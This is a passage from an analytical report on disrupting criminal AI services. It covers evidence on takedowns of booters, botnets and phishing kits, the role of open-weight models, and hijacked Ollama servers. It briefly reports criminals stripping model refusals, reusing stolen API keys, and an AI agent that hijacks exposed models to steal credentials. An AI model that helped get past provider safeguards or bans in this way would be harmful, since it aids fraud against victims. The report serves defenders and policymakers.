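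Talos recovered two emails that show how convincing the fraud could be. Criminals sent the almost identical messages about four minutes apart on 20 April 2026 to the accounts department of an American life-sciences company. The messages appeared to come from one of the company's real suppliers, a contractor in Wisconsin, and asked about unpaid invoices. They failed all three standard checks that email systems use to verify a sender, so a strict mail filter could have stopped them. But a busy employee expecting invoices from that contractor could easily have missed the signs of fraud.

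ARToken's panel and control server used the same registered domain, so suspending it could have taken both offline until the operators moved them. Kapko and Greig don't mention ARToken in their accounts of the September operation. If it shared servers with EvilTokens, it may have gone down at the same time, but a separately run copy could have continued.

Organisations can protect themselves from both services by turning off device-code sign-in, as Microsoft recommends wherever possible. Those that need it for meeting-room equipment can allow it for those accounts only. These restrictions would also help against other kits that use device codes. In *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks*, Okta suspects that some former Tycoon 2FA customers have switched to this method. Microsoft could protect many more people by blocking device-code sign-in by default, though some customers'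 printers and conference phones might stop connecting until an administrator made an exception.

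## How much earlier takedowns reduced crime

EvilTokens went offline too recently for anyone to know how much fraud its takedown prevented. Researchers have followed some earlier takedowns for months or years. Most of those takedowns targeted botnets, phishing kits or websites that sold attacks. Few of these targets depended on AI, so some of the results apply to criminal AI services better than others.

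### Measuring the effect of a takedown

If attacks fall after a takedown, the takedown may not be the reason. Attacks may have been falling already, or they may fall at that time every year. Researchers therefore use the earlier trend to estimate how many attacks there would have been without the takedown, and compare that estimate with the real number. This method is an interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain how to use it to study measures such as smoking bans, and their *Corrigendum* (2020) gives the correct equation:

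Y = β0 + β1T + β2X + β3(T − T0)X

Here Y is the number of attacks in a week, T is the number of weeks since the data began, and T0 is the week of the takedown. X is 0 before the takedown and 1 from then on. β0 is the number of attacks at the start, and β1 is how much the weekly number of attacks grows each week before the takedown. β2 is the sudden change in that weekly number at the takedown, and β3 is the change in its weekly growth afterwards.

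Suppose a market starts at 1,000 attacks a week and grows by 10 a week, so the model's trend reaches 1,500 in week 50. Police then seize the main sites, and attacks immediately drop by 450 (β2 = −450). If growth continues at 10 a week (β3 = 0), attacks stay 450 below the old trend. If they instead grow by an extra 45 a week (β3 = 45), they return to the old trend ten weeks later.

| Week | Expected without a takedown | Lasting fall | Temporary dip |
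|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1,490 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 55 | 1,550 | 1,100 | 1,325 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 1,150 | 1,600 |
| 95 | 1,950 | 1,500 | 1,950 |

The lasting fall and the temporary dip look identical in the week of the takedown, but over the first 50 weeks the lasting fall prevents 22,500 attacks and the temporary dip only 2,475. For the temporary dip, the researcher has to end the effect in week 60, because the equation would otherwise put the line above the old trend. Someone who ignores the trend could also mistake the lasting fall for a failure. By week 95 there are 1,500 attacks a week again, about as many as before the takedown, but there would have been 1,950 without it.

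The estimate depends on getting the expected trend right. Researchers can adjust for seasons and compare the results with a country or type of crime that the takedown didn't affect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise deciding what kind of effect to look for before seeing the results, since anyone who searches the data for dips will find some that happened by chance.

The model can also count displacement as a reduction in crime. If the customers behind those 450 attacks switched to a method that the researchers don't count, recorded attacks would fall and stay low, even though the number of victims hadn't changed. Data from a single service are the most misleading, because every customer who leaves looks like a crime prevented. Data on the whole market avoid that problem, but one service may be too small a part of the total for researchers to see what happened to its customers.

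Displacement is especially hard to measure with AI services. Outsiders can count attacks that flood a website with traffic, but they can't tell from a phishing email which model wrote it. Each model provider sees only the requests sent to its own models.

### Attack-for-hire sites

The best evidence comes from booters, websites where customers pay perhaps $10 to $20 a month to flood a website or home connection until it stops working. Police believe many customers are minors, and some use booters to knock opponents out of online games. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the number of attacks with the dates of police actions and court cases. Its main data came from honeypots, decoy servers that record attempts to use them in an attack. It also used the running totals of attacks that most booters display on their websites.

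Five events coincided with statistically significant drops:

| Event | Drop below the expected level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
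| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

These percentages come from a version of the model that estimates proportional changes. The coefficient for December 2018, for example, is −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, there were roughly a third fewer attacks than expected.

The closure of the Hack Forums section had the longest effect, although it didn't take any booters offline. It removed the place where customers found and compared booters. However, police in several countries arrested 34 booter users that December, within the same 13 weeks, so the closure may not have caused the whole effect.

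Collier and colleagues found these events by looking for periods when attacks fell below the trend and then matching them to the news. This is close to what Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against, and Collier and colleagues accept that something else may have caused the drops. Coincidence is less likely because the booters' own attack totals fell at the same times as the honeypot data, and because the effects varied by country in plausible ways. The Webstresser takedown, for instance, had clear effects in the United States and Germany but not in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks rose by 146%, probably in revenge.

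Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the December 2018 operation in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found a temporary reduction, but a smaller one, possibly because they looked at only a few months and so couldn't adjust for seasonal changes.

Two sources of data also helped Collier and colleagues notice displacement. Honeypots record only attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers, and the growth in those attacks levelled off after December 2018. But the booters' own attack totals started growing again in March 2019. The researchers believe sellers were switching to botnets, whose attacks honeypots don't record. Honeypot data alone would have made the operation look more successful than it was.

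### The booter takedowns of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, and US and British police arrested seven people. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters hit in May also came back, typically within two days. Their operators had learned to prepare, and the usual time from registering a new domain to getting the site running fell from eight hours to two. They had also moved some domains away from American registrars.

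Sites that returned on new domains after the December seizures got 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Yet the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Two booters responsible for more than half of the self-reported attacks survived both operations, and new ones opened. Counting only visits to the seized sites and their replacements would have made the takedown look like a lasting success.

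Even the six-week fall may be partly due to Christmas. The table shows the coefficients, converted to percentages, for December 2022 and for the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. The row for NETSCOUT, a company that protects networks against such attacks, covers the type most often associated with booters.

| Data | December 2022, with the takedown | Christmas 2021, without one |
|---|---|---|
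| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | No significant change |
| NETSCOUT alerts | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | No significant change |

In two of the four datasets, an ordinary Christmas produced about the same dip as a Christmas with a takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. The seizures in May had no significant effect in any of the datasets.

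Like a booter, a chatbot such as Kriminal is cheap and sold through a website that could return under a new name within a day, though its less committed customers may not follow. Some smaller booter sites disappeared along with Webstresser, probably because they had been reselling its attacks under their own names. A chatbot built on another company's model depends on that company in a similar way.

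The comparison works less well for EvilTokens. Someone who hopes to steal $100,000 has a much stronger reason to find another service than a teenager who wants to win a game. Fraud also isn't tied to school holidays, so police have less to gain from carefully timing a short disruption.

### Botnets that came back

In November 2008 two network companies disconnected McColo, a hosting firm in California whose servers controlled several of the largest spam botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but it was back to roughly its old level by the following spring. The computers in the botnets were still infected, so the operators only had to find a way to send them commands again.

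In October 2020 Microsoft used a court order and help from hosting firms to disable 94% of the control servers it had identified for TrickBot, a botnet that spread ransomware. The operators were infecting computers again within weeks. Police did more damage to Emotet, a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware. They took over its servers in January 2021 and used them to remove the malware from victims' computers that April. Emotet still returned in November, when TrickBot began installing it on computers already infected with TrickBot.

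Of these, McColo is the most like a model provider, because many criminal operations depended on it and failed together when they lost it. The three services failed for the same reason when OpenAI retired its old models. Recovery after McColo took months because the operators had to regain control of thousands of computers, but a wrapper with a second model supplier could recover in an afternoon.

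A wrapper has no infected computers to return to, though. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines still had the Conficker malware years after defenders had taken control of its domains. When a wrapper closes for good, the damage it has already done may continue, but it leaves no infected network for defenders to clean up or a successor to take over. Crime kits could return as Emotet did, because a seller whose kit has lost its victims and servers can get new ones from another criminal service that is still running.

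Police have responded by repeating their operations. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes the latest round of one campaign, in which authorities from Europe and North America spent a week in June taking down the servers behind malware sold to other criminals. Repeated takedowns may wear sellers down, but another round doesn't always have much further effect. The booter takedown of May 2023 failed less than five months after a more successful one.

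### Cutting off payments

Sellers can replace a domain in hours, but replacing a bank account that accepts card payments takes longer. In 2012 Damon McCoy and colleagues published a two-year study of websites selling counterfeit medicines and software, many of them advertised through spam. The researchers bought products to see which banks received the money, and found that a few banks handled most of the trade. When brand owners complained persistently through the card networks, some sellers lost the ability to take payments and struggled to find another bank.

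Collier and colleagues cite research showing that booters' revenue fell after PayPal closed their accounts, even though they started accepting Bitcoin. At vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, but the service probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. Some of the other 89% may have bought attacks from a competitor that still took PayPal, so we can't infer from vDOS's lost business how many attacks were prevented.

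Most criminal AI services already take cryptocurrency, so their customers already accept the inconvenience that deterred vDOS users. Closing payment accounts would do more harm to sellers that still use ordinary payment companies, as silver.inc did when it accepted PayPal for stolen access. Kriminal's payment processor could have closed its account, but Kriminal could probably have found another processor or asked customers to send cryptocurrency directly.

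A wrapper also has to pay for the model, a cost that booters don't have. If the provider refuses a suspicious card, the wrapper loses access to the model even if its customers are still paying. Intervening through the provider's billing is therefore more useful than targeting the seller's cryptocurrency wallet, unless the seller uses stolen API keys.

### The 92% fall at Tycoon 2FA

Tycoon 2FA's fake login pages captured passwords and authentication codes as victims typed them. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* links the kit to about 96,000 victims since 2023. After Microsoft and its partners seized the kit's domains in early March 2026, the number of phishing emails linked to it fell by 92%, according to Microsoft's review of April to June. Attacks had fallen much less after each of the booter takedowns.

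This figure compares June with an average month in the second half of 2025, rather than with the month before the takedown. Microsoft also gives the percentage change for each month, which makes it possible to work backwards to February:

| Period | Emails a month | Below the late-2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025, average | 15.1 million | – |
| February 2026 | about 8.7 million | 42% |
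| March | about 7.4 million | 51% |
| April | about 5.8 million | 62% |
| May | 1.5 million | 90% |
| June | 1.2 million | 92% |

Nearly half of the fall happened before the takedown. Between late 2025 and February, the volume shrank by about 11.5% a month. At that rate, it would have reached about 5.3 million in June, but the actual figure was 77% lower. A trend based on two points is only a rough guide, but the takedown still looks effective.

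The steepest drop came in May, two months after the seizure. By then the kit had also lost Cloudflare, whose service had made its pages harder to scan and take down, and its operators were registering many of their new domains under Russia's .ru. Microsoft doesn't separate the effects of the seizure and the loss of Cloudflare. If losing Cloudflare caused most of the decline, the case is better evidence of what a supplier can do than of what domain seizures can do.

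Microsoft also found that no other service had replaced Tycoon 2FA on a similar scale. Its total for phishing emails can't confirm this. The total was 2.7 billion in April and 2.4 billion in June, while Tycoon 2FA lost about 7.5 million emails a month between February and June, or about 0.3% as many. All of them could have moved to other kits without visibly changing the total. (Microsoft's earlier statement that Tycoon 2FA made up 62% of the phishing it blocked in mid-2025 must use a much narrower count.)

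Better evidence comes from phishing pages that make visitors pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated scanners. These pages were a Tycoon 2FA speciality. Attacks using them fell by more than 81% between March and June, and Tycoon 2FA's share of the sites fell from 41% to 12%. If its customers had moved to similar kits and carried on as before, the total should have fallen less.

They may have changed methods instead. Fraudulent calls through Microsoft Teams rose by about 80% in the first half of 2026, to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. But that means calls were already at more than five times that level in January, so most of the increase came before the takedown.

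Microsoft writes that criminals who lose one phishing kit often move to another, and that some moved to Tycoon 2FA. Some of these may have been customers of RaccoonO365, whose domains Microsoft seized in September 2025. But criminals using Tycoon 2FA sent more than 30 million emails in one month in mid-2025 and averaged only half as many a month over the rest of the year. Any RaccoonO365 customers who switched were too few to reverse that decline.

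The Tycoon 2FA result should apply fairly well to AI services that have to stay online during a crime, including kits like EvilTokens and the dating apps that used Claude. It is weaker evidence about chatbots that write phishing emails, because after one closes, customers can keep sending the emails they already have and get new ones from another chatbot.

### Did customers switch to device codes?

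Okta suspects that some Tycoon 2FA customers switched to device-code phishing, the method EvilTokens used. If those customers caused the method's growth, device-code attacks should have increased faster after early March, and the increase should roughly match the fall in Tycoon 2FA attacks.

The takedown can't have started the trend, because EvilTokens was on sale by mid-February and Coinbase traced payments to its operators back to October 2025. The takedown could still have sent customers to an existing service.

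One phishing kit can do much of the harm another did without matching its millions of emails. Microsoft links Tycoon 2FA to more than 55,000 victims among its own customers since 2023, or roughly 1,400 to 2,000 a month, depending on when in 2023 the count begins. EvilTokens compromised more than 12,000 inboxes in about seven months, or about 1,700 a month. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that EvilTokens broke into Microsoft accounts at a similar rate to Tycoon 2FA's long-term average.

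Coinbase's records could help show whether Tycoon 2FA's customers moved to EvilTokens. A jump in joining fees in the weeks after the takedown would suggest that they had, and payments from wallets that had also paid Tycoon 2FA would be stronger evidence. Coinbase has published only the total. Until someone publishes the payment dates, displacement is a reasonable explanation for part of EvilTokens' growth but not for its launch.

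### RedVDS and Outsider

Microsoft reports that RedVDS lost more than 95% of its infrastructure after an operation in January 2026. Some criminals had used RedVDS's virtual computers to send Tycoon 2FA emails. The figure shows that the operation badly damaged RedVDS, but it doesn't measure how much crime the operation prevented, because customers could rent computers elsewhere. TrickBot lost almost the same share of its servers and recovered. Counts of banned AI accounts don't measure how much crime the bans prevented either.

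Outsider, a phishing kit based in China, seems to be a counterexample. Google sued its operators on 12 June 2026, and the FBI announced its own action the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* reports that the FBI seized the main servers, an online shop, thousands of domains and about $100,000. Within a month of the lawsuit, the security company Group-IB found more than 700 phishing pages that customers had newly created, rather than old ones that the operators had rebuilt.

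Outsider survived the takedown but was much less active afterward, at least in the first month. The size of the fall depends on whether the 700 that Group-IB counted were pages or domains. Group-IB had found more than 100,000 phishing pages between December and May, or nearly 17,000 a month, so 700 new pages in a month would be a fall of about 96%. But elsewhere in the same article, Group-IB describes the 700 as domains, compared with more than 10,000 before the takedown. If it found those 10,000 over the same six months, the fall would be about 58%.

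Infosecurity Magazine also reported that Tycoon 2FA had resumed activity after its takedown. A service can reopen and still lose most of its business, so this doesn't contradict Microsoft's 92% figure.

AI played a smaller part in Outsider than in EvilTokens. Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites* reports that Google alleges the operators gave customers tutorials on getting Gemini to write code for scam pages. A finished page works without Gemini, so closing every account involved would not have taken the existing pages offline. Google sued, but acknowledged in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* that "Litigation alone won't end this."

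### Arrests, adverts and warnings

Seizures make a service harder to buy, while arrests can stop its operators from rebuilding it. The effect of arrests is hard to isolate because police usually make them alongside seizures. In December 2022 they arrested only seven people, yet 23 of the 48 booters never came back, so many operators must have given up for other reasons. One wrote on Telegram about police actions and the risk of relying on illegal income. Collier and colleagues found that publicity about court cases had no consistent effect on attacks.

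An arrest probably matters more when the person arrested has skills that others lack. The two men arrested over EvilTokens may be hard to replace. Almost anyone can set up a simple wrapper from open-source tools, so other sellers could easily replace one who is arrested.

Adverts aimed at buyers are much cheaper. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that told people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared the UK with the United States, where the adverts didn't appear. They indexed attacks on each country to 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of each trend. During 2017, the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the UK slope fell to −0.1 and the US slope rose to 6.8.

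This comparison is some of the strongest evidence in the booter research, because a worldwide change in the market should have affected both countries. The vDOS sentencing took place in Britain just before the campaign, but its effect there lasted only three weeks. Vu and colleagues estimate that the adverts cost a few thousand pounds. They note that attacks on the UK started growing again soon after the adverts ended, and that later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

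Many booter customers wrongly believed they were doing nothing illegal, so a warning gave them new information. Someone who had paid $1,500 for a kit to steal from companies would already know that was illegal. Warning adverts might work better on curious people who search for WormGPT and could otherwise spend $13 on a month of Kriminal. But police would have to word the adverts carefully, because using an uncensored chatbot isn't a crime in itself and many people searching would have lawful reasons.

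The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters to make customers distrust every booter. People who registered on them then learned that the site belonged to the police. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive within about a week of their peak. Scams are already common among criminal AI services, so a few fake ones might put off more buyers than they did in the booter market, as long as the police didn't give anyone a working criminal tool.

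Operation PowerOFF, an international campaign against booters, combined most of these methods in April 2026. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* reports that 21 countries took part. Police made four arrests, carried out 25 searches, took down 53 domains and sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* reports that they uncovered three million accounts, so most users probably got no personal warning, even if some had several accounts.

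The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* adds that American and Dutch authorities bought search adverts at the same time. It also shows that the trade had survived earlier enforcement. American prosecutors had charged more than 11 people and seized over 100 domains in four years, but two of the sites seized in April still claimed to launch tens of thousands of attacks a day.

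The public announcements include no measurement of the operation's effect on attacks. Researchers who measure it will struggle to separate the effect of the letters from that of the seizures and adverts, because they all happened at once. If the countries had sent their letters in different months, researchers could have checked whether attacks fell in each country after its own letters went out. Police could stagger the letters this way in the next round at little extra cost.

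To send personal warnings to an AI service's customers, police would first have to identify them. The model provider sees only the wrapper's account, so police would need the seller's database. Booter customers were easier to identify. Vu and colleagues found that only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through known proxies or VPNs, and none came through Tor, a network that hides users' locations. People who use a chatbot out of curiosity may be just as careless, but those who buy a fraud kit are probably more careful, and police may have only a Telegram name and a cryptocurrency address for them.

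## Open-weight models and what disruption cannot reach

A model provider can cut off a criminal only if the criminal depends on its servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's servers. The developer sees none of the requests, has no account to ban and cannot recall the copy.

The file still needs a computer to run on. What defenders can do depends mostly on who owns that computer.

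### Hosts, rented servers and home hardware

A commercial inference host, such as Groq in the EvilTokens case, can still read the prompts and close the account. But because many hosts offer the same popular models, a criminal who loses one host can get an identical model from another by changing an address and a key, without having to adapt to a different model as they would after losing Claude. Hosts therefore need to share what they learn. Some also promise not to store prompts, which protects lawful customers' confidential data but leaves investigators with no prompts to review afterwards.

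When criminals run an open-weight model on a rented server, no AI provider checks their requests or bans their accounts, as Pogorelec notes in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). The rental firm can switch off the server if someone complains, but a server that only runs a model may never contact a victim. Phishing emails written with the model are sent from elsewhere, so their recipients have no reason to complain to that firm.

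Criminals who own their hardware have no computing supplier to lose, but the hardware limits which model they can run. The minimum memory in bytes is roughly:

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. A model with 14 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, needs about 7 gigabytes of memory and fits on the graphics card of a gaming computer. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed the same way, needs about 500 gigabytes, which takes several data-centre chips. A criminal can therefore use a small model at home to write phishing emails, paying only for electricity, but would probably have to rent computers to run the strongest open-weight models.

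### Hijacked model servers

Some criminals run models on other people's hardware. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that accepts requests only from the same computer unless the owner changes a setting. It requires no password, so anyone can use the model once the owner opens it to the internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 of these exposed servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Most appeared only briefly. About 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of the sightings, and these are the most useful to a criminal who needs steady access to a model.

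The hijacker uses the model for free because the owner pays for the electricity. But the models are usually small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, mostly in compressed form. Such models can write phishing emails but are much less capable than the best open-weight models.

A later scan suggests that strangers find these servers quickly. KIberblick's German article *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) covers Rapid7's scan of 10 November 2026, which found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (55%). These signs included oddly named models that the owner was unlikely to have installed. Rapid7 counted far fewer servers than SentinelOne because it scanned on one day instead of adding up ten months of sightings, so the lower total doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

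Outside access also does not prove criminal use. Matt Lenhard's company Vectoral, which sells fraud detection, put 14 decoy model servers online in late October. They received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, but Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports that only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate something. Most of the requests only checked what was on the servers.

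Some intruders do use the models they gain access to. Sysdig describes an attacker who found an open Ollama server and connected it to a hacking tool, which could then send requests without a quota or a bill. Other attackers have automated the hijacking. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

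Nobody knows how much free computing is available to criminals this way. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. But 113,926 of them ran n8n, a tool that automates office tasks but doesn't supply its own model.

Takedown requests work poorly here because many of the servers are on home connections, and SentinelOne could not classify the networks of nearly a fifth. But the owners are victims, and most would presumably close the server if they knew. Internet providers could warn them, as they warn people with infected computers. Ollama could also require a password whenever its software is reachable from outside. KIberblick notes that an example command in Ollama's instructions makes the server reachable from other machines by default. Fixing the example would help new users,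 but not those who have already copied it.

Some hijacking may go through a company that can block it. In Rapid7's scan, 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the server's owner had signed in, a stranger could use the owner's account, and Ollama could notice the unusual activity and block it. Rapid7 did not test how many owners had signed in.

### When a criminal should switch

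A criminal with a choice will stay with a commercial model as long as its extra value exceeds its extra price plus the expected loss from bans:

v > p + n × L

Here v is how much more the criminal earns in a month with the commercial model than with an open-weight one, and p is how much more the commercial model costs to use. The variable n is the expected number of bans in a month, and L is the loss from each ban, including prepaid credit, interrupted work and any added risk of arrest. The figures in the table are invented.

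| Illustrative monthly figures | Phishing text | Mailbox analysis | Long intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra value (v) | $20 | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra price (p) | $5 | $200 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss from bans (n × L) | 0.5 × $60 = $30 | 2 × $800 = $1,600 | 1.5 × $15,000 = $22,500 |
| Gain from staying commercial | –$15 | $1,200 | $17,500 |

The phisher would be better off switching to an open-weight model, mainly to avoid the nuisance of replacing banned accounts. Either model can write a convincing email about an unpaid invoice, so the better one adds little. Price hardly matters either. Pogorelec reports that a reseller called CloseRouter advertised both commercial and open-weight models for about ten cents per million tokens. At that rate, 10,000 emails of 500 tokens each would cost 50 cents.

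For mailbox analysis, suppose a criminal searches 30 stolen mailboxes a month and earns $20,000 from each successful fraud. If the commercial model is better at working out who approves payments, it might raise the success rate from 2% to 2.5%:

30 × 0.005 × $20,000 = $3,000

This criminal makes more money by staying with the commercial model, but not by a wide margin. If the provider doubled its bans to four a month, the extra price and losses would come to $3,400, and switching to an open-weight model would pay. Switching would also pay if a new open-weight model raised the success rate to 2.3%, because the commercial model would then add only $1,200. A criminal can also use both kinds of model for different steps, as the operators of EvilTokens did.

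The better model, here the commercial one, gives an attacker an advantage in long intrusions because the AI agent has to get many steps right in a row. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and the agent completes each one 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 36% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in only 12%. With four attempts a month, the better agent succeeds about one more time, which is worth $50,000 in this example. That more than covers the cost of a ban in the middle of an intrusion, when the attacker may lose the work and the provider may warn the victim. If the target is so poorly protected that both agents always get in, the commercial model has no extra value.

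Bans can therefore reduce criminals' income only by a limited amount. If the provider permanently banned the criminal in the mailbox example, he or she would lose $1,200 of monthly income and earn the rest with an open-weight model. The provider would also lose the chance to identify and warn the victims.

Stolen access can keep criminals on commercial models for longer. Pogorelec describes a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, whose buyers paste in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. They pay nothing for the model and lose little when a provider revokes a key. This is cheaper than switching to an open-weight model if they would have to rent a server to run it. Protecting keys better would save the keys' owners money, but it would also push some of these criminals towards open-weight models.

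### The gap in capability

The further open-weight models lag behind commercial ones, the more a criminal service gains from using a commercial model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this gap on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In July 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held since then. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and on three new ranges the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

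The research group Epoch AI reached a similar result in October with its own index of cyber ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest range AISI had built. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten it, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). An attacker who wants that level of skill currently needs access to a commercial model, and providers can make that access harder to keep. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind commercial ones, criminals will be able to download a similar model around the middle of 2027.

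Open-weight models can already do serious damage, even while they lag behind commercial ones. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, less than it cost to join EvilTokens. Firefox's developers could protect users from such attacks, whichever model an attacker had, by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

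### Do open-weight models make takedowns pointless?

Criminals have used open-weight models since the trade began. One of the services in the Malla study ran on an uncensored version of Llama, and the seller of Luciferus probably uses Qwen. More capable attackers now use them too. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike as saying that the safeguards on older open models, such as DeepSeek's, are easy to overcome. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attackers gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

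Interest in open-weight models has also grown on criminal forums. The security company Bitsight studied 16 forums from February to August 2026, and Pogorelec reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Some members also removed the models' refusals themselves. But a forum member who recommends a model may never have used it in a crime.

The most authoritative evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending themselves. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post by three NCSC staff published on 24 November 2026, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack. Security testers originally built these programs to find weaknesses in systems with the owner's permission.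 According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the most prominent framework is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

The NCSC staff attributed the low cost of these attacks to combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." This supports the view that open-weight models are already useful for real attacks, but it also suggests that some attackers still pay for access a provider could cut off. The staff didn't publish how many attackers used each source, and some may have bought access to open-weight models from resellers. CloseRouter, for example, offered GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% below the official price. Someone who buys GLM that way may want to avoid the cost of running it rather than get a better model.

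MONST3R-AI is clearer evidence that commercial models still attract criminals, because it runs on keys for three companies' closed models. Serious attackers also continue to use Claude. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) lists a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed ways to exploit software flaws. These attackers could presumably have used open-weight models. However, Anthropic can only report on attackers who chose Claude, so its cases don't show what share of attackers prefer commercial models.

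A seller also needs a way to reach customers and take their money, whichever model the service uses. Crime kits need other services as well. The ARToken panel, for example, could put phishing pages online directly through Cloudflare accounts, according to Cisco Talos. Cloudflare can close such accounts even if the kit's models run on a private computer. Sellers also keep customer records, which police could obtain by seizing a server. Pogorelec reports that a 2026 breach of WormGPT exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users.

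Criminals who run a model only for themselves don't have these weaknesses, because they have no storefront to seize and no customers to frighten away. If downloading and running a model becomes easy enough, the sellers may lose their market, leaving police with fewer central targets. There is little sign of this yet. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7% on the forums Bitsight studied, but mentions of phishing fell by about the same amount.

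Takedowns can still disrupt organised services, especially crime kits, but they do little about phishing text and will become less effective against intrusions as open-weight models improve. Against intrusions, protecting the targets matters more than takedowns. The NCSC staff wrote that none of the weaknesses they had seen attackers exploit were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. The frameworks also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders notice them, though Martin notes that the NCSC has warned future versions may be stealthier.

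### Checking who rents computing power

Hosts and cloud companies could verify their customers' identities before supplying large amounts of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Companies could apply for an exemption if they ran a programme to deter abuse. The proposal covered services that let customers run software of their choice, so it might not have applied to an inference host that only answers prompts.

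Identity checks at cloud companies would give police a name to start from and make banned accounts harder to replace. But criminals already get past such checks elsewhere, and no study has established how much crime they would prevent here. The checks could also push criminals towards hosts in countries that don't require them.

A spending threshold would exempt most small customers from checks. Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company checks anyone who spends more than $1,000 a month, and that a machine able to run a large model costs $24 an hour. Running the machine continuously would cost about $17,500 a month, which would trigger a check. But a criminal could avoid the check by renting it for only 40 hours, for $960, or by splitting the work between several accounts. A phisher who needs one cheap graphics card would stay below any reasonable threshold. So the rule would probably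 affect people running services more than people running occasional attacks.

As with Anthropic's identity checks, some lawful customers would lose access because they lack the right documents or need to stay anonymous. Inference hosts could often achieve more by scanning prompts for clear signs of crime. They can do this without storing every prompt, but some customers chose an open-weight model to keep their data away from automated inspection.

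### Rules for sites that share models

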